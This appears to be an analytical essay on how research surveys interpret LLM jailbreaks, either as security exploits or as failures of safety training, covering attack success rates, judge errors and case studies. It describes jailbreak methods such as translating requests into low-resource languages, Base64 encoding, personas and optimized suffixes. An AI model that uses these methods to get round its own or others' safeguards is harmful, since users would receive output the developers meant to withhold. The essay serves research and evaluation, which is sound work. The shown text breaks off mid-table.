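# How surveys interpret jailbreaks: a security problem or a failure of safety training

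## Safety training, jailbreaks and the two ways surveys read them

A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained language model produce what its policy forbids. The word first meant removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device. People began applying it to chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users started sharing prompts on blogs and social media to get around the model's refusals. Researchers then published many papers on jailbreaks, followed by surveys that collect and organize this research.

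Surveys disagree, mostly without saying so, about what a jailbreak shows. Some treat it as a security problem, where an adversary has found a vulnerability in a product and the developer should fix it. Others treat it as a sign that safety training failed, because the model learned to refuse certain phrasings of a request but learned little about the request itself. Both kinds of survey cite many of the same attacks, but they can differ considerably in what they claim about alignment (the effort to make a model's behavior match what people intend) and in what research they call for.

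### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model is given an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Nobody labels the text as good or bad. From prediction alone, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and many languages, as well as what the text contains about scams and explosives. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) notes that users want a model that follows instructions usefully and safely, but the pretraining text contains few instructions paired with answers and plenty of bias and profanity.

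Safety training follows pretraining and aims to make a model behave safely, which includes refusing harmful requests. It uses mostly the same methods as the training that makes a model useful. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. In a supervised step, people write a good assistant's replies and the model learns to imitate them. For safety, developers can add harmful requests paired with refusals. In the next step, preference learning, people compare replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a separate "reward model" to predict those picks, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer variant, direct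 preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The comparisons have to teach the model two conflicting goals, being helpful and being harmless. In Anthropic's early version, some crowdworkers chose the most helpful and honest reply. Others did red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to draw out harmful replies, and ranked the replies they got. Refusal training is the part of safety training that teaches a model to decline certain requests.

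These steps change how the model tends to reply to a given kind of message, and none is designed to delete knowledge. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that RLHF also limits how far the model can drift from the original. A model that refuses to describe how a lock fails has very likely kept what it read about locks. Experiments with further training support this. Yi and colleagues report one in which training on 100 harmful examples, for no more than an hour on a single graphics processor, made safety-trained models much easier to jailbreak. A hundred questions and answers can hardly teach a model chemistry or hacking, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge.

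### What counts as a jailbreak

A bookshop might train its chat assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. The customer then asks for a table of the characters with the prison sentence each one receives, and the assistant fills it in. The same model has now revealed the murderer because the customer worded the request differently.

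Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, put this in general terms. They call the things a model has learned to avoid "restricted behaviors", and a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt $P$ for such a behavior by sending a modified prompt $P'$. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, write out the steps. An attacker starts from a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse, and applies some transformation $T$ to get the jailbreak prompt:

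$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$$

The safety-trained model $M$ returns a response $R = M(P_j)$, and the attack succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}.$$

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. It evaluates the response against the original request, without access to the disguised prompt. In the bookshop example, the judge must determine whether the reply reveals the murderer, regardless of whether it is a well-made table.

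A jailbreak gets a model to use an ability that it has but that its developer wanted to keep users from accessing. Older attacks on image classifiers instead cause errors, such as when altering a few pixels makes a system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

A jailbreak also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals produces a different model. Surveys differ on whether to count fine-tuning as a jailbreak attack. Yi and colleagues list it among the attacks. Xu and colleagues leave out attackers who can fine-tune the model or write the opening of its reply, because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behavior. The narrower definition makes it easier to say what a successful attack is evidence of.

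Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The attack success rate is a simple fraction, but it depends on who judges and on what counts as one attempt. In their formula for it, Xu and colleagues give the judge the disguised prompt, though they explained a few pages earlier why the judge shouldn't have it. This is probably a slip of notation, but taken literally it would mean that the judge in the bookshop example grades tables.

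### What a survey adds to a list of papers

Security venues call some surveys "systematizations of knowledge", or SoK. The name fits, because their writers choose the definitions, decide which results belong together, and interpret them. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by mechanism and defenses into five by where they sit in the system, from filters on incoming messages to filters on finished replies. They compare their framework with 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and find that 20 of them evaluated attacks by success rate alone. They then test 13 attacks and 5 defenses themselves, and end with directions for research. Another team could have read the same papers and made different choices at each step.

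The difference between the two readings is plainest in how surveys group attacks, such as translating a harmful request into another language. Yi and colleagues sort attacks first by how much access the attacker has to the model, so they put translation under "prompt rewriting", one of the kinds of attack that require only a chat window. Peláez-González and colleagues sort attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit, so translation would most naturally belong with the inputs that safety training never covered. Both groupings are reasonable, but the first leads readers to think about what attackers can do, and the second about what the model lacked.

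### The security reading and the training-failure reading

On the security reading, a jailbreak is an exploit by an adversary, and the right response is defenses, monitoring and patches. Yi and colleagues take this view, describing malicious actors who exploit a model's vulnerabilities and using their survey to match attacks with countermeasures. There is a good case for this reading, because real attackers exist and they adapt. Xu and colleagues stress that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to anticipate all of them. The model is also only one part of a product that may include filters, logs and staff who can close accounts. Security engineers have long experience of keeping imperfect systems in service, and they can block a flaw without knowing why it exists.

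In the training-failure view, a jailbreak shows what safety training failed to teach the model. Most surveys that take this view trace it to Wei and colleagues, who proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives, where refusing harm conflicts with other trained goals such as following instructions. The second is mismatched generalization, where the model's capabilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not. They concluded that jailbreaks may be inherent to how developers currently train models, and that making models bigger would not solve the problem by itself. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that also take images, explains jailbreaks by the same two causes. Peláez-González and colleagues keep both and add a third, a lack of robustness in areas where safety data is thin. The argument is that no set of human preferences could feasibly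 cover everything in the pretraining text, so the model's behavior is unpredictable in the regions left uncovered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes nearly the same argument, that models gain capabilities from extensive data but learn safety from limited data, and that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it happened to include. A related claim, called shallow safety alignment, is that safety training changes little beyond the first few words of a reply.

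### One case under both readings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the replies back and labeled each one by hand as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu.

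The paper's headline figure is higher, 79%, because it counts a request as a success if the model answered it in any one of four low-resource languages (languages with little digital text). That gives the attacker four tries, so the figure isn't comparable with the English one. The same count over four high-resource languages, including Mandarin and Italian, was 11%.

A security-minded reader would say that GPT-4's safeguards covered English well but Zulu badly, and that a cheap public translation tool let anyone bypass them. The response would be to translate incoming messages before screening them, add translated requests to the red team's test set, train the model on the ones that get through, and test again. Yong and colleagues say companies already follow roughly this routine, and they told OpenAI about the attack before publishing, as one would with a software flaw.

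Someone who holds the training-failure reading would start from the fact that GPT-4 understood Zulu well enough to answer, but its refusals hadn't extended to the language. They would then examine how far refusals generalize, for instance by safety-training a model in some languages and testing it in others. Wei and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Yong and colleagues also classify their finding as mismatched generalization, though they acknowledge showing only how the attack works, not why.

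A smaller result in the same paper fits both readings. Wei and colleagues had got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When Yong and colleagues tried Base64, it worked on 0.2% of requests, and they suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard in the meantime. The patch seems to have worked against Base64, but translation, which Wei and colleagues had already named as another disguise of the same general kind, still got through.

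The translation gap has narrowed since then, at least in the most heavily studied cases. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail, an older set of harmful requests in ten languages, on 13 newer models. The models gave unsafe replies 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some models still had larger gaps, such as 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1-8B. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that a single translated message now mostly fails against commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. Longer conversations worked much more often, drawing harmful replies in 42% to 71% of attempts in Kiswahili, depending on the model, and in 53% to 84% in English, so language was no longer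 the main weakness.

Other tests still find a wide gap between English and other languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests written directly in four West African languages, reports that refusal rates fall from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translated requests get through several open models, including Olmo and Gemma, 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals.

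Together, these results seem consistent with developers having repaired the languages that researchers test most. That would be a success for patching, but it is weaker evidence that refusals now generalize, since MultiJail has been public since 2023 and developers could have trained for its languages directly. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) similarly argues that patching after release helps, but that developers can only repair what somebody reports, and incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. In Gaikwad's small test, Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe answers (9%) to 375 requests in five other languages. The 79% from 2023 comes from a different model and gives the attacker four tries, so Gaikwad is too quick to treat the lower figure as a sign that developers had learned from earlier incidents.

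Both readings can be correct in this case, because the security reading concerns the deployed system, including whatever surrounds the model, while the training-failure reading concerns what the model learned. A company could put a translator and a filter in front of its model, stop every Zulu request in the test set, and have a safer product even though the model had learned nothing new. Confusing the two readings leads to mistakes, such as taking a patched product as proof that safety training generalizes, or a jailbreak of the bare model as proof that the whole product is unsafe.

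A reader judging a survey can start by identifying whether it treats jailbreaks as a security problem or a failure of safety training, since that interpretation shapes its definitions and groupings even when it is unstated. The next step is to check the evidence, beginning with who judged the attacks and what counted as an attempt. The reader can then check the survey's claims about security or training against experiments that could have contradicted them. The last step is to trace each recommendation to its source, because some will rest on the evidence and others only on the survey's initial interpretation.

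## How to tell which reading a survey takes

Survey writers seldom announce which reading they hold, and their vocabulary doesn't settle it, because nearly everyone in this literature writes about attacks, vulnerabilities and guardrails. Five markers in the body of a survey are more reliable:

1. The definition of a jailbreak. On the security reading it is a way past a safeguard. On the training-failure reading it is a harmful request that the model's refusals failed to cover.
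2. The assumed attacker. Security work needs someone with a goal and some amount of access to the model. On the training-failure reading the attacker can be missing altogether, or can be just a means of finding the model's worst behavior.
3. What the categories sort by. Sorting by the attacker's access or technique points to the security reading, and sorting by weaknesses that training left behind points to the training-failure reading.
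4. What counts as a defense. Filters, monitoring and limits on access protect a product whatever its model has learned. New training data and training methods aim to change what it learned.
5. The explanation of why attacks work. Look for a stated cause, and then for any later passage that depends on it.

For each marker, a reader can note the heading or sentence that answers it, or "no answer" if there isn't one. The definition is the weakest of the five markers. Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to faults in training, but they define a jailbreak as bypassing safety mechanisms to get unsafe output, and any security researcher could use the same definition. The categories and the explanation deserve the most weight, because a writer who sorts dozens of attacks by cause has to choose a cause for each one.

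### Two fairly clear cases

The survey by Yi and colleagues is the easiest to classify. They assume malicious actors and divide them into white-box attackers, who can see or change some of the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who can only send messages and read replies. They then divide each group's attacks by technique. A black-box attacker, for instance, can fit a request into a template, reword it, or have another language model write the prompts.

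One survey divides defenses into those that work on the prompt and those that work on the model. It lists safety training among the model-level defenses, along with a separate model that screens replies. It assesses training as an engineer would assess any component: supervised training on safe examples is moderately cheap to run, but good examples are expensive to collect, and a few harmful ones can undo the result. Listing training as a defense is therefore weak evidence that a survey interprets jailbreaks as a failure of safety training. Whether the survey treats training as one protective layer or as the place where the fault lies is better evidence.

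Yi and colleagues do give a cause in one passage, where they write that ciphers and low-resource languages are underrepresented in the data, which leaves attackers an opening. This is close to mismatched generalization, but they expect that models with better command of languages and codes might detect such attacks more easily, whereas Wei and colleagues argued that new capabilities create new ways to attack. The survey otherwise sorts attacks by access and technique, so this one passage isn't enough to change its coding from security.

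Peláez-González and colleagues want to shift the discussion from how people write jailbreak prompts to why the prompts succeed. Their top-level categories are the three causes described earlier, plus a fourth for attacks that mix them. They call the gaps in alignment structural and say jailbreaks will remain possible as long as competing objectives and mismatched generalization persist.

The survey's subcategories draw on security thinking. It groups the robustness attacks, which rely on a model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, by the attacker's access, by whether the attack alters the request or adds text to it, and by whether the result is readable, on the grounds that each group calls for different defenses. For attacks where the user writes the opening of the model's reply, it advises vendors not to offer functions that allow this, which is access control and doesn't change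 the model. The survey still belongs with the training-failure reading because its main categories and its explanation both fit it, but some of its advice on defenses is ordinary security practice, which matters to anyone citing that advice.

### One survey that holds both readings

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. It discusses jailbreaks mainly under two of the challenges, and the readings under each differ enough that two people could cite it for opposite views.

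Section 3.2 starts from the shortcomings of finetuning, the further training of a pretrained model. According to the section's title, finetuning methods "struggle to assure alignment and safety". Anwar and colleagues write that models keep undesirable knowledge after safety finetuning, and they cite jailbreaks as one of several pieces of evidence. Another is that a little further training can undo the safety finetuning. A third is that models still show stereotypes in situations that developers hadn't tested, which happens even without an attacker.

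Anwar and colleagues then ask how deeply finetuning changes a model. Several studies theorize that it adds only a thin wrapper around capabilities from pretraining, but they also report a finding by Clymer and colleagues that it sometimes adds new capabilities, which would be a deeper change. They are also doubtful about patching, because red teams working by hand produce few examples, and a model trained on those may learn an incidental feature of them instead of the general rule. The remedies they suggest all change the model: finetuning methods that generalize better, supervision of the model's reasoning steps, and "unlearning" to try to remove specific knowledge.

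Section 3.5, which has "Threaten Security of LLMs" in its title, starts from a conflict between a party that restricts what a model may do and a party that supplies an input to get around the restriction. Anwar and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from related attacks by who these parties are. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the model creator's restrictions. In direct prompt injection, the user gets around the restrictions of a developer who built an app on the model. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. These distinctions would matter little in the finetuning section, which is about what the model learned.

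The proposed remedies also differ. In section 3.5, they consider filters that flag improbable text, automatic paraphrasing of incoming messages, and checks on finished replies, and they note that such safeguards could be practical even if the model itself remains vulnerable. One of their research questions is whether developers can design secure systems around models that are not robust. They compare this work to security research, where attacks and defenses improve in an endless cycle.

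Yet the same section's opening describes weak robustness as typically "a symptom of deeper hidden problems with the model or its safety training", which defenses help to eliminate or conceal. The distinction between eliminating and concealing a problem belongs to the training-failure reading, because a security engineer would have little reason to object to a filter that reliably hid a flaw from every attacker.

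Sections 3.2 and 3.5 share some evidence. Section 3.2 uses results with Base64 and low-resource languages to show that finetuning generalizes unpredictably and to support a call for benchmarks of generalization. Section 3.5 uses the same results to illustrate one of three classes of attack, "exploiting limited generalization of safety finetuning". The other two classes are psychological tricks, such as giving the model a persona, and automated optimization of the prompt. Because the first class is defined by a fault in training and the other two by what the attacker does, how a reader codes the list depends on which class they look at.

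Sections 3.2 and 3.5 also use the same finding for different purposes. Lin and colleagues found that finetuning mostly affects the early part of a reply. Section 3.2 uses this as evidence that finetuning is superficial. Section 3.5 uses it to explain why a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, then offers both a training remedy (teaching the model to backtrack) and a security remedy (filtering out the agreeable opening).

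Discussions of training also borrow security terms. In their section on finetuning, Anwar and colleagues compare a capability that developers don't know about to a "zero-day vulnerability", a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has found it. A reader who classified passages by counting security terms would misjudge this one.

Reading only the summaries would also mislead. Anwar and colleagues summarize each challenge in a table. The paragraph on finetuning cites jailbreaks as a sign that safety finetuning is superficial, but the one on security leaves out the remark about symptoms and safety training. Someone who used only the table would classify section 3.5 as treating jailbreaks simply as a security problem.

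Their definitions may partly explain why jailbreaks ended up in two places. They call a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm, setting intentional harm aside. A malicious user's jailbreak is intentional, so it fits more easily under security than under safety in that sense. The model's failure to do what its developer wanted is still a question about alignment.

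### Citing an explanation and adopting it

The two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed are so well known that citing them is weak evidence of which reading a survey takes. Shayegani and colleagues explain both at length, with a diagram and worked examples. They point out, for instance, that GPT-4 could read Base64 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't, so the stronger model was vulnerable to an attack that failed on the weaker one. A reader who saw only that explanation would conclude that the survey treats jailbreaks as a failure of safety training.

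In the rest of their survey, Shayegani and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of system under attack: text-only models, models that also take images, and larger systems such as groups of agents. They describe each attacker by access, entry point and goal, as is usual in a threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants and can do). They also contrast their survey with one that takes a data-centered view, saying that they organize the literature "instead of attributing the vulnerability to data".

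When they come to the possible causes of attacks, they list five:

- adversarial examples exploit patterns that many networks share
- training includes too few adversarial examples
- models and filters handle long texts badly
- alignment is never perfect
- attackers can assemble forbidden content from harmless-looking pieces

The list doesn't include competing objectives or mismatched generalization, though one item on it, the shortage of adversarial examples, is close to mismatched generalization. Their summary table pairs each defense with an attack and has no column for the training failure the defense might repair.

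Of the surveys compared here, the one by Shayegani and colleagues comes closest to citing the training-failure explanation without using it, though they do rely on it in places. In their passage on output filtering, they argue that safety training is simple compared with what the model can do, so attackers can encode requests in forms the safety data never included. For this reason, they say, some researchers propose adding safeguards outside the model. They also use mismatched generalization to explain why manual patching can't keep up with automated attacks. In the filtering passage, they reasonably use a training-failure explanation to argue for a security remedy, so a reader has to code the explanation and the defenses separately.

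A useful test is to ask what else in a survey would have to change if its explanation of jailbreaks were deleted. The survey by Peláez-González and colleagues would lose its whole taxonomy. In the survey by Shayegani and colleagues, a few arguments would lose their premise, but the categories, the list of causes and the table of defenses would stay the same.

The test also helps readers avoid the opposite mistake, which is underrating an idea because a survey mentions it only briefly. Anwar and colleagues make limited generalization one of their three classes of attack, so the idea matters more to their security section than their footnote suggests. That footnote is the only place in the section where they acknowledge the two causes, which they call a "related list".

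### Titles, venues and funders

Despite its military-sounding title, *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng, 2026) mainly sorts 43 jailbreak methods by the weakness each exploits and whether that weakness arises in training or inference. Training-derived weaknesses include thin coverage of some kinds of input and human-like habits learned from the data, such as deference to authority. Inference-derived weaknesses come from how the model processes text as it runs. For example, long or distracting prompts can dilute its attention, and it tends to continue whatever its reply has already begun. By primary label, 29 methods exploit training-derived weaknesses and 14 exploit inference-derived ones.

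Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier surveys, including Yi and colleagues' survey, for describing how attacks work but explaining little about why they work. The criticism fits Yi and colleagues' categories but is a little unfair to their passage on underrepresented data. Peláez-González and colleagues had already sorted attacks by cause in 2025, but Zhou and colleagues omit that survey from their comparison with related work.

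The inference-derived group also shows that the two readings aren't the only possible ones. A limit in the model's design is neither an adversary's cleverness nor, strictly, a failure of safety training. Researchers can disagree about whether a problem comes from design or training. Zhou and colleagues attribute the tendency to keep complying to the way models generate text one token at a time without looking back, and propose safety checks during and after generation. Anwar and colleagues attribute it to finetuning that affects only the early part of a reply, and suggest finetuning the model to recover. If such finetuning worked reliably without a design change, that would count in favor of their account. For now, a third code, "model design", is better than forcing these passages into one of the two readings.

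A survey that sorts attacks by cause doesn't prove those causes, either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to measure how much each mechanism contributes to an attack's success when several are present, and that some quantities in their formulas can't yet be measured directly. Peláez-González and colleagues likewise present the two causes from Wei and colleagues as a prominent hypothesis. The coding records what the writers believe, whether or not they are right.

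Funders and venues are no better guides than titles. Peláez-González and colleagues' survey came out of a project with Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute, so its acknowledgments would lead a reader to expect a security survey. Shayegani and colleagues prepared slides for a tutorial-style presentation at a computational linguistics conference, but their categories are based on the system under attack.

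Surveys with nearly identical titles can take different readings. *From LLMs to MLLMs*, the 2024 survey described earlier, explains jailbreaks by competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The abstract of *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) instead describes growing security risks, with attacks sorted by impact and visibility, and defenses by when they respond and what technique they use.

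Abstracts are more informative than titles, but they rarely cover all five markers. The abstract of *Jailbreaking LLMs* (Hakim and colleagues, 2026) clearly uses security language, describing a "security threat landscape", a taxonomy running from simple prompt manipulation to attacks through images, and a need for security by design. It reports success rates separately for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and for black-box attacks on proprietary models, so the attacker's access is at least partly clear. It doesn't explain why safety training leaves room for the attacks. The abstract by Shayegani and colleagues also reads like that of a security paper, and it doesn't indicate that the survey spends pages on failures of safety training. A code based only on an abstract should therefore be provisional.

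### Coding a mixed survey

Most surveys are mixed to some degree, so it makes more sense to code sections than whole works. For each section that discusses jailbreaks, the coder can record the five answers and where each one appears, then label the section "security", "training failure", "model design", "mixed" or "unclear". If the categories and the explanation agree, they should decide the label. If they conflict, as in the security section of Anwar and colleagues, the label should be "mixed", with a note of which reading each marker supports. The coder shouldn't average the labels into a verdict on the survey, because topics split into more sections would count for more.

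Classifying a survey takes some judgment, so a second coder helps. In Zhou and colleagues' study, all three authors labeled every attack independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and returned to borderline cases at the end. This procedure would also suit surveys, particularly for deciding whether a survey's explanation of jailbreaks affects the rest of its analysis.

The table applies the markers to the surveys discussed so far. One is by Xu and colleagues, who define the attacker narrowly to study failures of the model itself, but group defenses by their position in the system.

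| Survey or section | Definition of a jailbreak | Attacker | Categories sort by | Counts as a defense | Why attacks work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues, 2023 | Exploiting vulnerabilities to bypass alignment | Described by access, entry point and goal | Kind of system under attack | Filters, red teaming, adversarial training, human feedback | Wei and colleagues' two causes, then a separate list of five | Security, with training-failure passages |
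| Anwar and colleagues, 2024, section 3.2 | A prompt that draws out what finetuning was supposed to prevent | Mostly absent | Limits of finetuning | Better finetuning, unlearning | Finetuning changes the model superficially and generalizes unpredictably | Training failure |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024, section 3.5 | A user's input that gets around the model creator's restrictions | The user | One training gap and two attack techniques | Filters, paraphrasing, training to backtrack | Usually problems in the model or its safety training | Mixed |
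| Yi and colleagues, 2024 | A prompt that gets replies against usage policy | Malicious, with or without access to internals | Access, then technique | Prompt screening, safety training, a second model | Mostly technique, with one passage on underrepresented data | Security |
| Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025 | Bypassing safety mechanisms to get unsafe output | An adversary, with access used for subgroups | Weakness left by training | Broader preference data, filters, limits on functions | Gaps in coverage, conflicting goals, poor robustness | Training failure |
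| *Jailbreaking LLMs*, 2026, abstract | An attack that circumvents safety alignment | Black-box for proprietary models, with open-weight models counted separately | Attack types, from simple to sophisticated | Layered protections, security by design | Not explained | Security, provisional |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Manipulating prompts to bypass defenses | Treated in a second, practical taxonomy | Weakness and its origin | Measures matched to each weakness | Uneven data, learned habits, limits of attention and generation | Mixed: training failure and model design |
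| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | A transformed request that the model answers | Can't finetune the model or write its reply | Attack mechanism | Controls at five points in the system | Failures in the model's own behavior | Mostly security |

The last column leaves out a lot of detail, so it helps to follow one attack through several surveys. Greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches automatically for a string of mostly meaningless text that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a request. Yi and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack because the search uses the model's internals. Anwar and colleagues classify it under optimization. Peláez-González and colleagues say it exploits a lack of robustness, while Zhou and colleagues say it mainly exploits the model's dependence on how its reply begins. Shayegani and colleagues list it among attacks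 on text-only models, but explain that the added string makes the model favor predicting likely text over its safety training, which is a case of competing objectives.

These descriptions are largely compatible, since an attack can need access to a model's internals and also exploit a weakness in its training. But they lead readers to expect different defenses to work. Yi and colleagues themselves report that strings found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the attackers couldn't see. A reader who knows only that the attack is white-box might instead expect a vendor to be safe if it keeps its model's internals private.

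When citing a survey that takes both readings, it is safest to name the section that supports the claim. Anwar and colleagues, for example, treat jailbreaks as a security problem in one section and as a failure of finetuning in another, so a sentence that attributes only one of these readings to them is half true. Adding "in their section on security" or "in their section on finetuning", whichever applies, makes the sentence accurate.

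## How to check what a survey's attack results can show

An attack success rate depends on the attacks used, the models attacked and the judge that scored the replies. Surveys often quote the rate without those details, then base a claim about security or training on it. Before accepting the claim, a reader can check which models the researchers attacked, which requests they used, what the attacker could do, whether they tested a model alone or a whole product, and who or what judged the replies.

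### Models, requests and attackers

The first things to check are the names and release dates of the models tested, because newer models usually resist old attacks better. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-ran 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and mostly found this pattern. They also found that an attack could succeed less often on a small model than on a large one because the small model couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and drifted off topic. A low success rate of this kind isn't evidence of good safety training.

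For the requests, the most useful thing to look for is a baseline showing how often the model answers them without an attack. The usual definition of a jailbreak assumes that the model would refuse the plain request, but developers forbid different things. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that some benchmarks, such as HarmBench (a widely used set of harmful requests), treat reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A combined score then mixes how well a model resists attacks with what its developer chose to forbid.

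The attacker is the hardest part to define. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could agree on limits, such as changing each pixel by no more than 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreak research has no comparable limit, since an attacker may send any text, and no formal definition of "harmful". It is also unclear which attacks should count, since asking a model to repeat a harmful passage may produce harmful text without revealing a new weakness.

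Without a limit on the attacker, a low success rate shows only that the attacks somebody tried have failed. Schwinn and colleagues express this with bounds. If $\delta^*$ is the worst change in a model's output that any permitted attack could cause, then

$$\underline{\delta} \le \delta^* \le \overline{\delta}.$$

Attacks give a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is, and a mathematical proof of robustness would give an upper bound. Nobody has made such proofs practical for large language models, so jailbreak surveys have only the lower bound. Both teams also noted in early 2025 that human attackers still outperformed automated ones, which suggests that automated tests make models look more robust than they are.

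The number of tries matters as well. Suppose a survey tests 13 attacks, each of which succeeds on 10% of requests, and suppose they succeed independently. The chance that at least one of them works on a given request is

$$1 - 0.9^{13} \approx 0.75.$$

The 13 attacks have an average success rate of 10%. If they succeeded independently, someone who tried all 13 would get an answer about three times out of four. Real attacks aren't independent, because some requests are easier to get past a model than others. If all 13 worked on exactly the same requests, the combined rate would still be 10%, and with little enough overlap it could reach 100%. Whatever the overlap, the combined rate is at least as high as the best single attack's.

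If jailbreaks are read as a security problem, the combined rate is what matters, because an attacker needs only one method that works. If they are read as a failure of safety training, the separate rates are more useful. A model that resists ciphers but fails in long conversations has a specific gap that someone could study, and readers can't see that gap from the average.

Testing a claim about security requires attacking the whole product, while a claim about training has to be tested on the model alone. If an attack on a commercial system succeeds, it got past the model and any safeguards around it, but if it fails, an outside researcher can't tell which part stopped it. Rando and colleagues add that companies patch these systems without announcing it, so the same test may give a different result a month later.

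### How judges distort a success rate

When attacks rarely succeed, even a fairly good judge can overstate their success rate, because it has many failures to misclassify. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures will count 90 real successes and 90 false ones. It will report a success rate of 18%, when the true rate is 10%.

In general, if the true rate is $s$, the judge catches a share $r$ of successes, and it flags a share $f$ of failures, then

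$$\text{reported ASR} = rs + f(1-s).$$

With the same judge, an attack that truly succeeds 80% of the time would score 74%, and a defense that blocked every attack would appear to let 10% through. The judge's errors raise the scores of weak attacks and lower those of strong ones, so the differences between attacks look smaller than they are.

Huang and colleagues show how much judges can disagree. They sent 660 jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o mini, left out the refusals, and labeled the remaining 330 replies by hand. By their standard, which requires a complete answer to the harmful request, 73 replies (22%) were successes. They also ran several published judges on the same replies. The precision and recall they report imply a success rate of about 92% under the judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark and about 8% under the StrongREJECT judge. A two-step judge that relies on Llama Guard, a model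 built to classify unsafe text, flagged none of the replies.

Some of this spread comes from different definitions, since JailbreakRadar counts partial help as a success. The test is also deliberately hard. Ordinary results contain many flat refusals, which most judges recognize, so the spread there should be smaller.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same 330 replies and on 400 others that include refusals. Mu ran every judge that needs a language model on the same one, a version of Qwen with its refusals removed. StrongREJECT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% for a perfect judge, was 85.0% on the 330 replies, compared with 37.5% in the earlier test by Huang and colleagues. They had run it on GPT-4o mini, which may explain much of the difference. To identify a judge listed as "StrongREJECT" in a survey,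 a reader therefore also needs the underlying model and the score that counts as a success.

JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best of the six judges. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies and 95.2% of the 330. Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, so a judge might have an advantage on its own team's data. JADES did best on both datasets, including the one made to test JailMeter.

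A judge can also get roughly the right total while misclassifying many individual replies. Mu's figures for the JailbreakBench judge imply that it counted about 85 of the 330 replies as successful attacks, or 26%, not far from the true 22%. But about 30 of those were failed attacks, and it missed 18 successful ones. The total is accurate enough for an overall success rate, but a comparison of attack types could be badly wrong if the errors cluster in some of them.

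Rando and colleagues describe a related problem in tests of defenses. If a defense filters replies with a model similar to the judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful replies, so the defense will look nearly perfect. They also warn that an attack might fool the judge as well as the model it targets.

### Checking the results of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues ran their 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 requests from HarmBench. The table gives their average attack success rate for each model and the rate of the best single attack on it. An attacker with all 13 could achieve at least the second rate.

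| Model | Released | Average over 13 attacks | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 61.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 56.6% | 96.0% |
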